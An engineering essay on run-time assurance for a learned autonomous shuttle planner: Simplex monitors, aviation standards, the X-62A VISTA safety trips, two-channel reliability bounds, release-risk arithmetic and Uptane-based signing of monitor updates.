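The proof requires the monitor to account for every command the planner could give. Designers can easily assume, without noticing, that the planner will behave reasonably.

Acceleration is one example. The shuttle cannot accelerate at top speed, but it can at 5 m/s, where the formula gives a limit of 7.2 metres, including the check cycle. If the planner has just commanded full acceleration, say 1.5 m/s², and the motor keeps pulling until the brakes take hold, the shuttle needs 9.1 metres to stop. A monitor with the shorter limit might work for years with a planner that accelerates gently, then fail after an update to one that accelerates harder.

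Steering raises the same problem. A monitor that checks only the road straight ahead relies on the planner not to swerve into a lamp post at the side. Engineers can extend the check to every obstacle the shuttle could reach by steering as sharply as possible, or they can enforce a steering limit outside the planner, as comma.ai's panda does for cars.

The monitor can also depend on the controller's version through the top speed it assumes. A new planner cannot exceed the 8 m/s limit if the motor's electronics enforce it, but if the limit is only a setting in the planner, an update could raise it to 10 m/s. The monitor would then have to start braking 22.7 metres from an obstacle on a dry road, which is beyond the 21-metre range of a sensor chosen for 8 m/s on a wet road.

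The data a monitor reads matters as much as its limits. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a set of slides from the aerospace company Collins, lists four things a monitor can watch: the learned component's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, and the state of the whole system. How well a monitor keeps working after the controller is updated depends greatly on which of these it watches.

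- A monitor of the system's state, such as the shuttle's speed and distance to an obstacle, needs no information about the planner.
- A monitor of outputs can apply fixed limits to any planner, provided that the format and meaning of the commands stay the same.
- A monitor of inputs that looks for conditions in which the planner is known to perform badly needs a new list after each retraining.
- A monitor of internal state looks for patterns of activity inside one particular network, and a retrained network may not produce the same patterns.

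Cofer tested a design that combines several of these. A neural network used camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a taxiway. Separate monitors estimated the same position using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could command the aircraft to slow down or halt. To provoke errors, the developers trained the network only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

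Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, so it was specific to one version of the network. Cofer used it to let the aircraft recover after slowing or halting. Using a monitor that may go out of date for this purpose is sensible as long as the other monitors can stop the aircraft again.

Cofer also questions whether engineers can define a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They can for the shuttle, because distance and speed are easy to measure. It is much harder when the monitor has to recognise a pedestrian, which usually takes another learned model.

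### Proofs checked by computer

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and the conditions it depends on are easy to forget. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center verified the switching logic of Simplex with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their tool supports proofs about systems with parts left undefined, so the untrusted controller remains a black box.

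They proved a general rule that reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions. For the shuttle, these are:

1. At the start, the shuttle is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the planner in charge holds or braking would be enough.
2. From any safe state, as long as the monitor checks often enough, the shuttle stays safe under the planner. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, braking is still enough.
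3. From any state in which braking is enough, the shuttle stays safe for as long as it brakes.

A fourth condition applies if the planner can regain control. The monitor's check must pass again at that moment, so that the planner does not drive off while a pedestrian is still too close. Engineers also need to leave a gap between the limits for switching to the brakes and switching back to the planner, or the shuttle could alternate rapidly between the two.

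One of NASA's examples has two drones flying towards each other, one of which must sidestep in time. It has to begin when the gap between them is no more than

D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the separation to maintain, V the maximum speed of each drone, τ the longest time between checks and A the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time that the drone needs to move sideways by D. With a separation of 20 metres, speeds of 10 m/s, checks every half second and an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the sidestep has to start 110 metres away.

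Slagel and colleagues assume that V limits how fast the black box can fly. On a real drone, something other than the untrusted controller has to enforce this limit. Their proofs cover a mathematical model of the drone, and a programmer can still make mistakes when turning that model into code.

Another example in the paper shows how easily that could happen. A drone following another must brake before it gets too close. The printed formula makes the trigger distance slightly shorter when the monitor checks less often, but it should be longer. If the drones' speeds differ by 10 m/s and the follower brakes at 2 m/s², the formula's margin above the minimum gap falls from 25 metres with continuous checks to 24 metres with one check per second. Basic mechanics gives 35 metres for one check per second. The error appears to be a slip in the text, and NASA publishes the proof files separately. But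 an engineer who copied the printed formula would have an unsafe monitor and a proof that seemed to support it.

### Simplex with learned controllers

Neural Simplex, a design from 2020, applies the Simplex architecture to a neural network that learns by trial and error. While the fallback is in charge, the network can retrain on the mistakes that triggered the switch, then regain control. The controller may therefore change several times in one day, but the safety proof still holds because it covers any controller.

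Black-box Simplex drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. In each cycle, the fallback proposes a complete plan, such as braking to a stop along a given path. The monitor simulates the planner's next command followed by this plan. If the result is safe, the monitor lets the planner's command through and stores the fallback's plan. If not, the machine carries out the last plan that passed. Engineers can then replace the fallback as freely as the planner, but they need an accurate simulation that finishes in time. Updating that simulation also changes the safety mechanism.

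Maderbacher and colleagues criticize much earlier work for assuming a verified fallback and correct switching logic. They argue that without the verification, none of the guarantees hold. They compute the recoverable region from models of the machine and the fallback, and their method enforces the safety requirement for any possible advanced controller. These calculations have to be conservative, and the errors add up, so the region can be much too small and the fallback then takes over unnecessarily.

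Their solution is to enlarge the region during operation. When the controller is about to leave the known region, the fallback takes over as usual. The software then analyses the state the controller was heading for. If it can prove that the fallback would have handled that state, it adds the state to the region and does not intervene there again. If it cannot, it tries to construct a patch for the fallback, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. They tested the method on case studies including a simulated racing car.

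In this design, the region grows to fit the states that one controller visits. A new controller will visit others, so after an update the vehicle may brake needlessly more often until the software has extended the region again. The vehicle would remain safe, but extending the region changes the monitor, so the one in service would no longer be the one that reviewers approved, and two vehicles in the same fleet could have different monitors. An assessor would have to approve the program that extends the region as well as its initial result.

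Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built a more conventional version on a single chip. A hypervisor separates the neural network, which runs under Linux, from a protected area that contains the monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors. For a pendulum, they calculated the recoverable region. For a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they could not easily write equations for every unsafe situation, so they set limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Most vehicle developers would also have to set such limits, which give a weaker guarantee than a calculated region.

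The fallback prevented faults caused by the neural network in both the pendulum and the rover, but these systems are very different from vehicles on public roads. Three of the seven researchers are affiliated with Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge remaining difficulties in their September 2025 preprint. Alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Engineers also have to account for the time messages take to travel between the two areas of the chip.

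### Rules from aviation

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the drone standard introduced earlier, turns Simplex into requirements that a manufacturer can take to a regulator. Engineers usually call it F3269-21. The standard uses the term run-time assurance to distinguish this approach from the traditional practice of verifying every component before flight.

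ASTM separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the limit counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the controller caused it. For the shuttle, the limit is contact with an obstacle and the threshold is 15.5 metres. The component that checks incoming data can compare independent measurements, such as the shuttle's wheel speed and the change in its satellite-measured position.

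In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the new edition, which they helped to write. The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Likewise, under the ISO 26262 split, the shuttle's monitor carries the full ASIL D requirement.

They also describe how to find gaps. The developer lists every condition in which the controller is supposed to operate, and checks that each has a monitor to detect trouble and a fallback to deal with it. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. On ice that allows braking at only 1 m/s², the shuttle would need 36.8 metres to stop. If its sensor has a range of 21 metres, the shuttle stays in the depot or drives much more slowly.

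The committee had upgrades in mind throughout. In 2020, Cofer described the goal as letting manufacturers develop the complex function further "without requiring vehicle recertification". The aim ASTM published a year later was only to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval", so a manufacturer cannot assume that the regulator will have no questions about a new controller. If an upgrade takes the aircraft into new conditions, such as higher speeds, the search for gaps must also be repeated.

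Aviation had an older rule for keeping fixed and changeable software apart. *DO-178C*, the main guidance on airborne software, lets manufacturers designate some software as user-modifiable, which an airline may then change through an approved procedure. Typical examples are databases and settings for a particular aircraft. According to *DO-248C*, a companion document that answers common questions, section 5.2.3 of *DO-178C* protects the fixed software from the modifiable software. It also says the manufacturer should show that the modifiable part can be changed only by the approved means. The FAA's *Order 8110.49*, a US directive on software approval, has a chapter on user-modifiable software that includes a section on protection.

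With the monitor as the fixed part and the planner as the modifiable part, the first provision is close to freedom from interference. The second also covers the update route. For the shuttle, it would mean showing that nobody can alter the planner through a maintenance port or a forgotten test tool. This is an analogy, since the category was designed for changes by airlines, and a neural network that flies the aircraft is far more consequential than a database. Still, aviation engineers already had a way to approve fixed software next to software that changes.

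### Two hundred limits on a fighter jet

One example of a monitor that stays the same while the controller changes is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades to test flight control systems. In 2022, engineers upgraded its hardware and software so that machine learning models could fly it.

They did not change the core of its safety system. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well". He also said the moment after a trip is disconcerting, because things still seem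 to be going wrong before they slowly improve.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, described 12 flights with AI agents flown from December 1 to 16, 2022. One programme flew long-range engagements against a simulated opponent, and a separate programme practised dogfighting. Engineers could switch from one programme's algorithms to the other's in minutes, and pilots sometimes completed tests for both within hours. An official from the long-range programme said the design of the safety trips let his team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

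Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight (DARPA is the US military's research agency). Less than a year after it was first installed, the AI was dogfighting against human pilots in real F-16s, at distances down to 2,000 feet and speeds of 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots did not have to switch it off during any of these dogfights.

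Kohler does not say which components changed, so the figure of 100,000 lines alone cannot prove that nobody touched the safety system. The evidence for that comes from Gray, who says of the trips that "we left those alone".

The programme continued in April 2026, when an AI agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, and says that integrating the agents and testing them on the ground took three months. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) notes that the Air Force did not reveal the tests until August 4.

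A parallel campaign installed an agent from an outside supplier. It also tested enhanced safety rules that stop an autonomous vehicle from exceeding limits set by its users, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. It is unclear from the announcement whether these rules are an extra layer above the old trips or a change to them, so we can be confident that the core stayed the same for the 2022 upgrade but not for 2026.

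The X-62A supports the claim that a well-designed monitor can stay fixed while controllers change quickly, but it's a much easier case than the shuttle. The Air Current describes the AI's operating conditions as tightly constrained, and Gray says every test counted as "low risk", no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. The fallback ends with a trained pilot taking over, and the safety pilots could also disconnect the AI when no limit had tripped. Nobody on the shuttle can do either. The published accounts come largely from organisations that run or supply the programme, and they don't include how many times the monitor tripped, which would show how much the flights relied on it.

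Nearly all this experience also comes from one aircraft, but that is beginning to change. Taylor (2026), in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, reports that an AI agent has started flying an F-16 from a second programme, VENOM, which is converting several of the jets. The conversion kit connects to the flight controls without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot still sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

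## Deciding whether the monitor needs its own update route

A monitor whose limits are valid for any planner can stay the same when planners are replaced, as the X-62A's safety trips did. Whether it needs its own update route depends on how often something other than the planner forces it to change and how much risk each extra release adds.

### What forces a monitor to change

The shuttle's monitor uses a speed, a distance and a few stored numbers, so engineers can list in advance the events that would require changing it.

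| Event | What changes in the monitor | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a defect in the program or its requirement | Code or limits | Immediately, if the monitor could miss an obstacle |
| Someone finds a security flaw in a library or in the code that receives messages | The affected code, then a new build | Within days or weeks |
| The operator fits new brakes, tyres or obstacle sensors | Values for braking, delay or sensor range | Together with the new part |
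| The shuttle gets a steeper route, a higher top speed or winter service | Limits, or the conditions in which it may run | Before the new service starts |
| A supplier withdraws a processor or operating system | The build, and sometimes the code | Over several months |
| The developer retrains the planner but keeps the same interface and speed limit | Nothing | Not needed |

A program can have no bugs and still implement a defective requirement. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor on board was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset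 that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a better threshold would have solved the problem, and suggest redesigning the data connection.

New operating conditions can make unchanged software unsafe. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the inertial platform from the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5 in the mistaken belief that its operating conditions there would be no more demanding.

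Commercial parts keep a system affordable, but their suppliers repeatedly replace them, which can force a change the developer never wanted. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1996), in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, call this the "vendor-driven upgrade problem".

Engineers can retrain the planner without changing the monitor, as long as something outside the planner enforces the planner's limits. If the new planner causes more trips, they have to recheck the monitor's reliability but don't have to rewrite the monitor.

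For the shuttle, these events might add up to two monitor changes a year, against 26 new planners.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood worked on the assessment in the early 1990s, and the problem of combining the two systems' figures led to his later paper with Rushby.

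Experiments have shown that two programs do not fail independently, even when separate teams write them. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats the first program is more likely to defeat the second. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, the joint failure rate is one in a million, the product of the two rates, plus a covariance term that measures how far the programs tend to fail on the same demands. Assessors rarely know the value of this term.

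Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by making a different claim about the simple channel. They ask how likely it is to be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Then:

probability that both fail ≤ p × q

The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on the next demand. Knowing that it contains one gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on that demand, so the probability that the complex channel fails can be multiplied by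 the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

For a monitor that watches a controller, the same reasoning gives a rate per hour:

accident rate ≤ M + F × q

F is the rate at which the planner does something dangerous, and M is the rate at which something shared by the planner and the monitor makes both fail. Littlewood and Rushby consider q = 0.001 a modest and achievable target for a simple monitor. They give a similar formula for false alarms, which make the shuttle brake needlessly. The target for false alarms can be much stricter, because the monitor alone causes them.

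The bound has several conditions:

- The monitor must be simple enough for perfection to be believable. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, repeat this restriction. A monitor that is itself a neural network would not qualify.
- Perfection refers to the safety requirement, such as "never hit an obstacle", and not to a detailed specification, which may be wrong.
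- Testing and analysis of the finished monitor must have found no fault. A single one destroys the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel.
- Assessors must count shared sensors, shared mechanisms and shared misunderstandings separately, in M.
- The fallback needs its own safety argument, because the analysis covers only whether the monitor raises the alarm.

In an example for a two-channel shutdown system, Littlewood and Rushby take p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, then add a probability of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from common causes.

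Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that estimates built on these assumptions remain cautious as long as nobody observes a failure, but can become too optimistic once a channel has failed. In one case, failures of the complex channel lead to the counterintuitive conclusion that the system is certainly perfect, because the estimates assume that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the planner does. A monitor that stops the shuttle after even one planner error would then have to be perfect. Real planners make errors in service, so an assessor should use the bound when approving a monitor but should not raise q's credibility after every successful trip.

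### What an update does to the claim

A new planner changes F but not q, so the developer needs new evidence about how often the planner does something dangerous, but the analysis of the monitor still holds. A new monitor makes q uncertain again, even if the planner is the same. A joint release that rebuilds both programs makes both F and q uncertain, and it can also raise M because the programs share a build and installation. Littlewood and Rushby's examples of shared mechanisms are sensors and similar hardware, but a shared update route also fits the definition.

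It may seem that a good record for the old version should carry over to a new version that engineers believe is better. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much of it does. Suppose assessors know that the old version fails with probability p on each demand, and have confidence c that the new one is no worse. The most they can safely claim is:

expected failure probability of the new version ≤ 1 − (1 − p) × c

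If the old monitor missed 1 obstacle in 1,000 and assessors are 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the upper bound on the new monitor's miss rate is about 1 in 10. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that a worse monitor would miss every obstacle, but testing soon lowers it. In a related example that adds a 1% doubt about the old monitor's figure, 1,000 representative tests without a failure lower the bound to about 1 in 1,000. More tests hardly improve it unless assessors also thought that the old monitor might be perfect. If they gave that a 50% chance, 10,000 tests without a failure would lower the bound to about 1 in 27,000.

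Every monitor release requires these tests. At 1,000 tests per release, two releases a year need 2,000 tests and 26 need 26,000. Much of this testing can run in simulation, provided that the simulated obstacles and road conditions match those in service.

Assessors can be too generous even when they are certain that the new version is better. Littlewood and colleagues show that one natural method, updating beliefs about the old version with the new version's test results, is optimistic. Passing the tests rules out a very bad program, because such a program would fail quickly. But if the old version was very bad, the new one could be just enough better to pass the tests and still be too bad for service. In one of their examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 successful tests is about three times the one this method gives.

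If a monitor misses an obstacle in its 600th test, engineers may also be tempted to fix the fault, discard the earlier results and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a 1997 finding that it is more cautious to keep the old failure and successes in the record and assume that the fix made no difference. The paper applies this to safety-critical software that has to pass a set number of random demands.

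### The danger added by each release

Suppose, for illustration, that the planner gives one hazardous command per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident per million hours (10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour). This is a sound bound if "1 in 1,000" is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If it is a measured miss rate, multiplying assumes that the planner's errors don't cluster in situations that are hard for the monitor.

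Now suppose the monitor is part of 26 joint releases a year. Each release has a 0.1% chance of disabling it, and the operator takes 1,000 hours of continuous operation to notice and repair the fault. A year has 8,760 hours.

time without a monitor = 26 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 26 hours a year

added accident rate = (26 / 8,760) × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The total is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, so releases now account for three quarters of the risk. With only two monitor releases a year, the shuttle spends an average of two hours without a monitor and the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

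A bad joint release can also damage the planner. If it makes hazardous commands ten times as frequent during the 1,000 hours when the monitor is off, the total rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 30 times the original rate, even though each program still looks reliable for almost the whole year.

The time that the operator needs to notice and repair the fault has a large effect. The table gives accidents per million hours.

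| Time to notice and repair | Two monitor releases a year | 26 joint releases a year | 26 joint releases, planner also ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 24 hours | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 hours | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 336 hours (two weeks) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.2 | 4.0 | 30.7 |

Releasing the monitor and planner together and repairing a damaged monitor within a day is safer than releasing them separately and repairing it after 1,000 hours, unless the planner is damaged too. An operator with little money might therefore start with a daily test that shows the monitor an artificial obstacle and checks whether the brakes respond. The test would find a monitor that has stopped working, but could miss one that brakes slightly late on a wet road.

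Without such a test, a disabled monitor can go unnoticed for a long time. Tesla owners noticed the faulty release of October 2021 within hours because their cars braked needlessly, but a monitor that has stopped checking for obstacles gives no sign of it until the planner makes a mistake.

Infrequent releases have no advantage if nobody notices a disabled monitor and it stays in service until the next release replaces it, which takes two weeks under the joint schedule and six months under the separate one. Under both schedules, the shuttle is then without a working monitor for an average of just under nine hours a year, and the accident rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

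The calculation also assumes that every monitor release is equally risky. A team that releases a monitor twice a year gets less practice than one that releases one every two weeks. If its releases were 13 times as likely to go wrong (1.3% each), it would lose the whole benefit.

The effect of a bad release on a whole fleet is easy to miss in averages. If 100 shuttles run continuously, one of their planners gives a hazardous command about every ten hours, so a release that disables every monitor at once is likely to lead to an accident within a day. Separate monitor releases also carry this risk, because a protective program with its own update channel can still fail everywhere at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

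### The case for joint releases

Joint releases keep untested pairs of programs off the road. Suppose some shuttles are slow to install updates, and three planner versions and two monitor versions are in service at once. Engineers may have six pairs to test if the programs are released separately, but only three if they are released jointly, and each of those has already passed its tests as a package. An untested pair can be dangerous even if both programs work. A new monitor might brake correctly but report that it braked in a format the old planner can't read, and the planner might then drive off as soon as the monitor releases the brakes.

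Rolling back is also simpler, because the operator restores one package that has already carried passengers and doesn't need to work out which old planner goes with which monitor. But if a bad planner forces the operator to go back two versions, the shuttle also loses any monitor fix in those two releases. The operator might then have to choose between a dangerous planner and a monitor with a known security flaw.

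Vehicle approval also tends to favour a single package. Regulators approve a vehicle type in a defined configuration, and UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check that an update is compatible with the configuration of the vehicles that will receive it. With joint releases, the record for each shuttle can be one version number. Separate releases need a list of approved pairs, which is more work, but each pair is still a defined configuration. An approval for "planner 41 with monitor 3" doesn't require the manufacturer to rebuild monitor 3 whenever planner 42 comes out.

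Frequent use keeps an update route working. A separate monitor channel may go unused for months, and the staff who know it may leave. When a serious defect appears, the team may find that a signing key has expired or that nobody remembers the procedure. Sha and colleagues describe a factory that stopped improving its software after its programmer left, and a team that rarely updates its monitor could have the same problem.

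Most of these benefits come from testing the two programs together, and a developer can do that without rebuilding the monitor. Every two weeks, engineers can test the new planner with the exact monitor file already in service. The release then lists both versions but installs only the planner. The developer gets a tested pair and a single configuration record, and rebuilds and reinstalls the monitor only when it needs to change.

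A full joint release still makes sense in some cases. If a monitor has to read the planner's commands and their format changes often, both programs need to change together. A prototype with an attentive safety driver can tolerate more risk from updates. A very small company may have nobody outside the planner team qualified to review a monitor. A second signing key would add little protection there if the same overworked engineer held both.

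### Comparing the four arrangements

The rates below are based on the illustrative figures above and assume that a fault takes 1,000 hours to notice and repair. For the shared channel, they also include an assumed 0.01% chance that each planner installation disables the monitor through the common installer. Repair times are rough estimates for a small fleet.

| Arrangement | Accidents per million hours | Main risk | Cost | Speed of repair |
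|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 1.0, until someone finds a defect or conditions change | Known defects remain in service | Low at first, high if every shuttle needs a new part | Weeks or months |
| Joint release | 4.0, or about 31 if a bad release also makes the planner ten times worse | One bad build damages both programs | One channel, but 26 monitor builds to verify each year | Hours in an emergency, otherwise up to two weeks |
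| One channel, separate approval and signing | 1.5 | The shared installer corrupts the monitor | A second review team and key, and tests of version pairs | Hours or days, depending on the reviewers |
| Fully separate channel | 1.2 | Untested pairs, or a channel that fails after months of disuse | Two complete channels to build, staff and practise | Hours if the team has practised, otherwise days or weeks |

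The largest improvement comes from leaving the monitor out of releases that don't need to change it. The planner team could do this by changing its release schedule, without separate keys or a separate team. The reason for separate approval is to guard against rushed changes and shared mistakes. The calculation doesn't measure that protection, so an assessor has to judge it from how the company works.

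For this shuttle, one channel with separate approval and signing looks like the best choice. It removes most of the added danger and keeps a delivery system that the operator uses every two weeks. A fully separate channel would prevent another 0.3 accidents per million hours, all caused by the shared installer. A hardware lock that stops the planner's installer from writing to the monitor's memory could prevent nearly all of these accidents without a second delivery system.

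## Building and locking the monitor's update channel

If the planner and the monitor share a delivery channel, the shuttle must be able to tell whether the monitor's reviewers approved a new monitor file. The planner team, the delivery server and the shuttle's main computer may all handle the file, and any of them could replace it. Uptane's *Standard for Design and Implementation*, a public specification for vehicle updates, assumes that attackers will eventually break into part of the system. Its designers wanted the update system to fail only if an attacker compromised at least two parts. They wrote it for cars, lorries and motorcycles, but name automated shuttles as a possible use.

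### Two repositories and four signing roles

Uptane uses two servers, called repositories. One, the Image repository, stores every program file that any vehicle might install, along with signed descriptions of those files. People manage it, and they change it fairly rarely, perhaps every two weeks. They keep the important signing keys offline, for example on a USB stick in a safe-deposit box, so an intruder on the server cannot use them.

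The Director repository selects the files for each vehicle. It has to respond to thousands of vehicles at any hour, so it runs automatically and keeps most of its keys online. Anyone who breaks into the Director can sign instructions with those keys. But a vehicle that makes all of Uptane's checks installs a file only if the Image repository's signed description of the file matches the Director's instructions.

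Each repository has four signing roles. The last column gives the number of signatures that Uptane's *Deployment Best Practices* suggests for the Image repository.

| Role | What it signs | What it prevents | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key after its replacement | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each program file | Installation of a forged or altered file | 3 of 4 |
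| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current Targets files | Combinations of files that do not belong together | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot file | Hiding an update by repeating an old answer | 1 of 2 |

A hash is a number calculated from a file's contents. Unlike a simple checksum, it protects against deliberate changes as well as accidental ones, because it is impractical to construct a different file with the same hash.

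The Targets role on the Image repository can delegate part of its authority, so a carmaker can let its brake supplier sign files for the brake computer and nothing else. The Director cannot delegate, and the reviewers of the shuttle's monitor will have a delegated role, so their signatures will exist only on the Image repository.

### What the vehicle checks before it installs a file

One computer in the vehicle, the Primary, downloads updates for the others, which Uptane calls Secondaries. The Primary starts by sending the Director a signed list of the software that each computer is running. The Director compares the list with its own records, works out which new files are compatible, and signs instructions for that vehicle. The Primary then carries out what Uptane calls full verification:

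1. It obtains the current time from a secure source, so that it can reject expired files.
2. It checks the Director's Root file. A new Root file needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.
3. It checks the Director's Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets files, in that order. Each must have enough valid signatures, must not have expired and must not be older than the last one it accepted.
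4. It checks the same four files from the Image repository, and follows any delegation to the role that may sign for the program in question.
5. It compares the two descriptions of the program. The name, size and hash must be identical, and so must any other details that the developer has marked as having to match.

The receiving computer then checks that the program file itself has the right size and hash, is meant for that type of hardware, and has a release counter no lower than the previous version's. After installation, the computer signs a report of what it is now running.

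Uptane permits partial verification for vehicle computers that are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. A Secondary using partial verification checks the time and the Director's Targets file but ignores the Image repository, so what it installs depends on a single signature.

The shuttle's monitor should not rely on partial verification. An attacker who had the Director's Targets key and could send messages on the vehicle's internal network could install any program on the monitor. That key is online, in the same system that delivers planners every two weeks. The reviewers' signatures would not prevent the attack, even if the operator kept the approval keys in two safes, because a partially verifying computer never reads those signatures.

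Replacing a stolen key is also harder. A partially verifying computer does not normally process Root files, so it has no secure way to learn over the air that a key is no longer valid. *Deployment Best Practices* recommends bringing the vehicle in for a manual update.

Monitors often run on small chips, which may be unable to fully verify updates. Using a slightly larger chip is usually the cheapest solution. Otherwise, a technician can update the monitor at the depot with the wireless route disabled. This is slower, but manageable for a small fleet with two updates a year.

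### Who signs for the shuttle's monitor

This design gives the monitor its own small computer, which acts as a Secondary with full verification. The main computer runs the planner and acts as the Primary. On the Image repository, the Targets role delegates planner files to the planner team and monitor files to the monitor's reviewers.

The developer might require two of three signatures on each monitor file, with one key held by the monitor team, one by the company's safety manager and one by an outside assessor. A thief would then need two keys to sign a file, and losing one key would not stop releases. However, the monitor team and the safety manager can still sign a file without the assessor seeing it, and they may well do so when management wants a change quickly.

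Uptane also supports multi-role delegation, in which several roles must each sign the same description. The monitor team and the assessor could each be a role with two keys, either of which can sign for it. For a rough comparison, suppose that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost in a year, and that these events are independent.

| Signing rule | Thief can sign | Nobody can sign | Company can sign without the assessor |
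|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| Two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.03% | Yes |
| Monitor team and assessor, one of two keys each | 0.04% | 0.02% | No |

Both shared rules are far better than a single key, and their risks of theft and loss differ too little to matter. None of these figures holds if all the keys are in one office safe. The multi-role rule suits the shuttle better, because the assessor has to sign every monitor. The operator then needs to agree with the assessor on how quickly someone will look at an emergency fix, including at weekends.

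A mistake in the delegations can undo these protections. Each delegation lists the filenames it covers and, optionally, the types of hardware. If the planner team's delegation covers every filename and comes first in the list, the planner team can sign monitors too. If that delegation names no hardware type, it also applies to the monitor's computer. The developer should therefore restrict the planner team's delegation to planner filenames and the planner's hardware.

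The monitor's delegation can also be terminating, which means a vehicle stops searching if the monitor's reviewers have not signed the file. Uptane advises against terminating delegations without a compelling technical reason, but keeping every other role from signing the monitor seems to be one.

### A list of permitted version pairs

The signatures show that the right people approved each program, but not that anyone tested the two together. To establish that, the shuttle needs a signed list of permitted planner-monitor pairs, identified by the hashes of the program files. Suppose the shuttle is running planner 41 with monitor 3, and planner 42 and monitor 4 are both ready.

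| | Monitor 3 | Monitor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 41 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Planner 42 | Not permitted | Permitted |

The shuttle can start with planner 41 and monitor 3, update to monitor 4, and then update to planner 42. At every step, it runs a pair that testers have approved. If the monitor update fails, the installer leaves planner 41 in place.

This works only because monitor 4 is compatible with the old planner. Otherwise, the shuttle would have to change both programs at once, or neither. Uptane does not guarantee such all-or-nothing installation. *Deployment Best Practices* suggests ways to arrange it, such as having one computer coordinate the others and confirm that all are ready before any switches, but a permanent fault in that coordinator can still leave the vehicle with a mixture of old and new software. It is simpler to require each new monitor to work with the planner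 already in service. Testers can check this against a compatibility contract, which sets out what each program requires of the other.

By default, the Director alone decides which versions go together, so an attacker who controls it can send incompatible ones. Uptane also lets the vehicle check for conflicts using information signed with offline keys. Finding a compatible set among hundreds of programs can take a huge amount of computation, but looking up one pair in a list is quick, even for a small chip.

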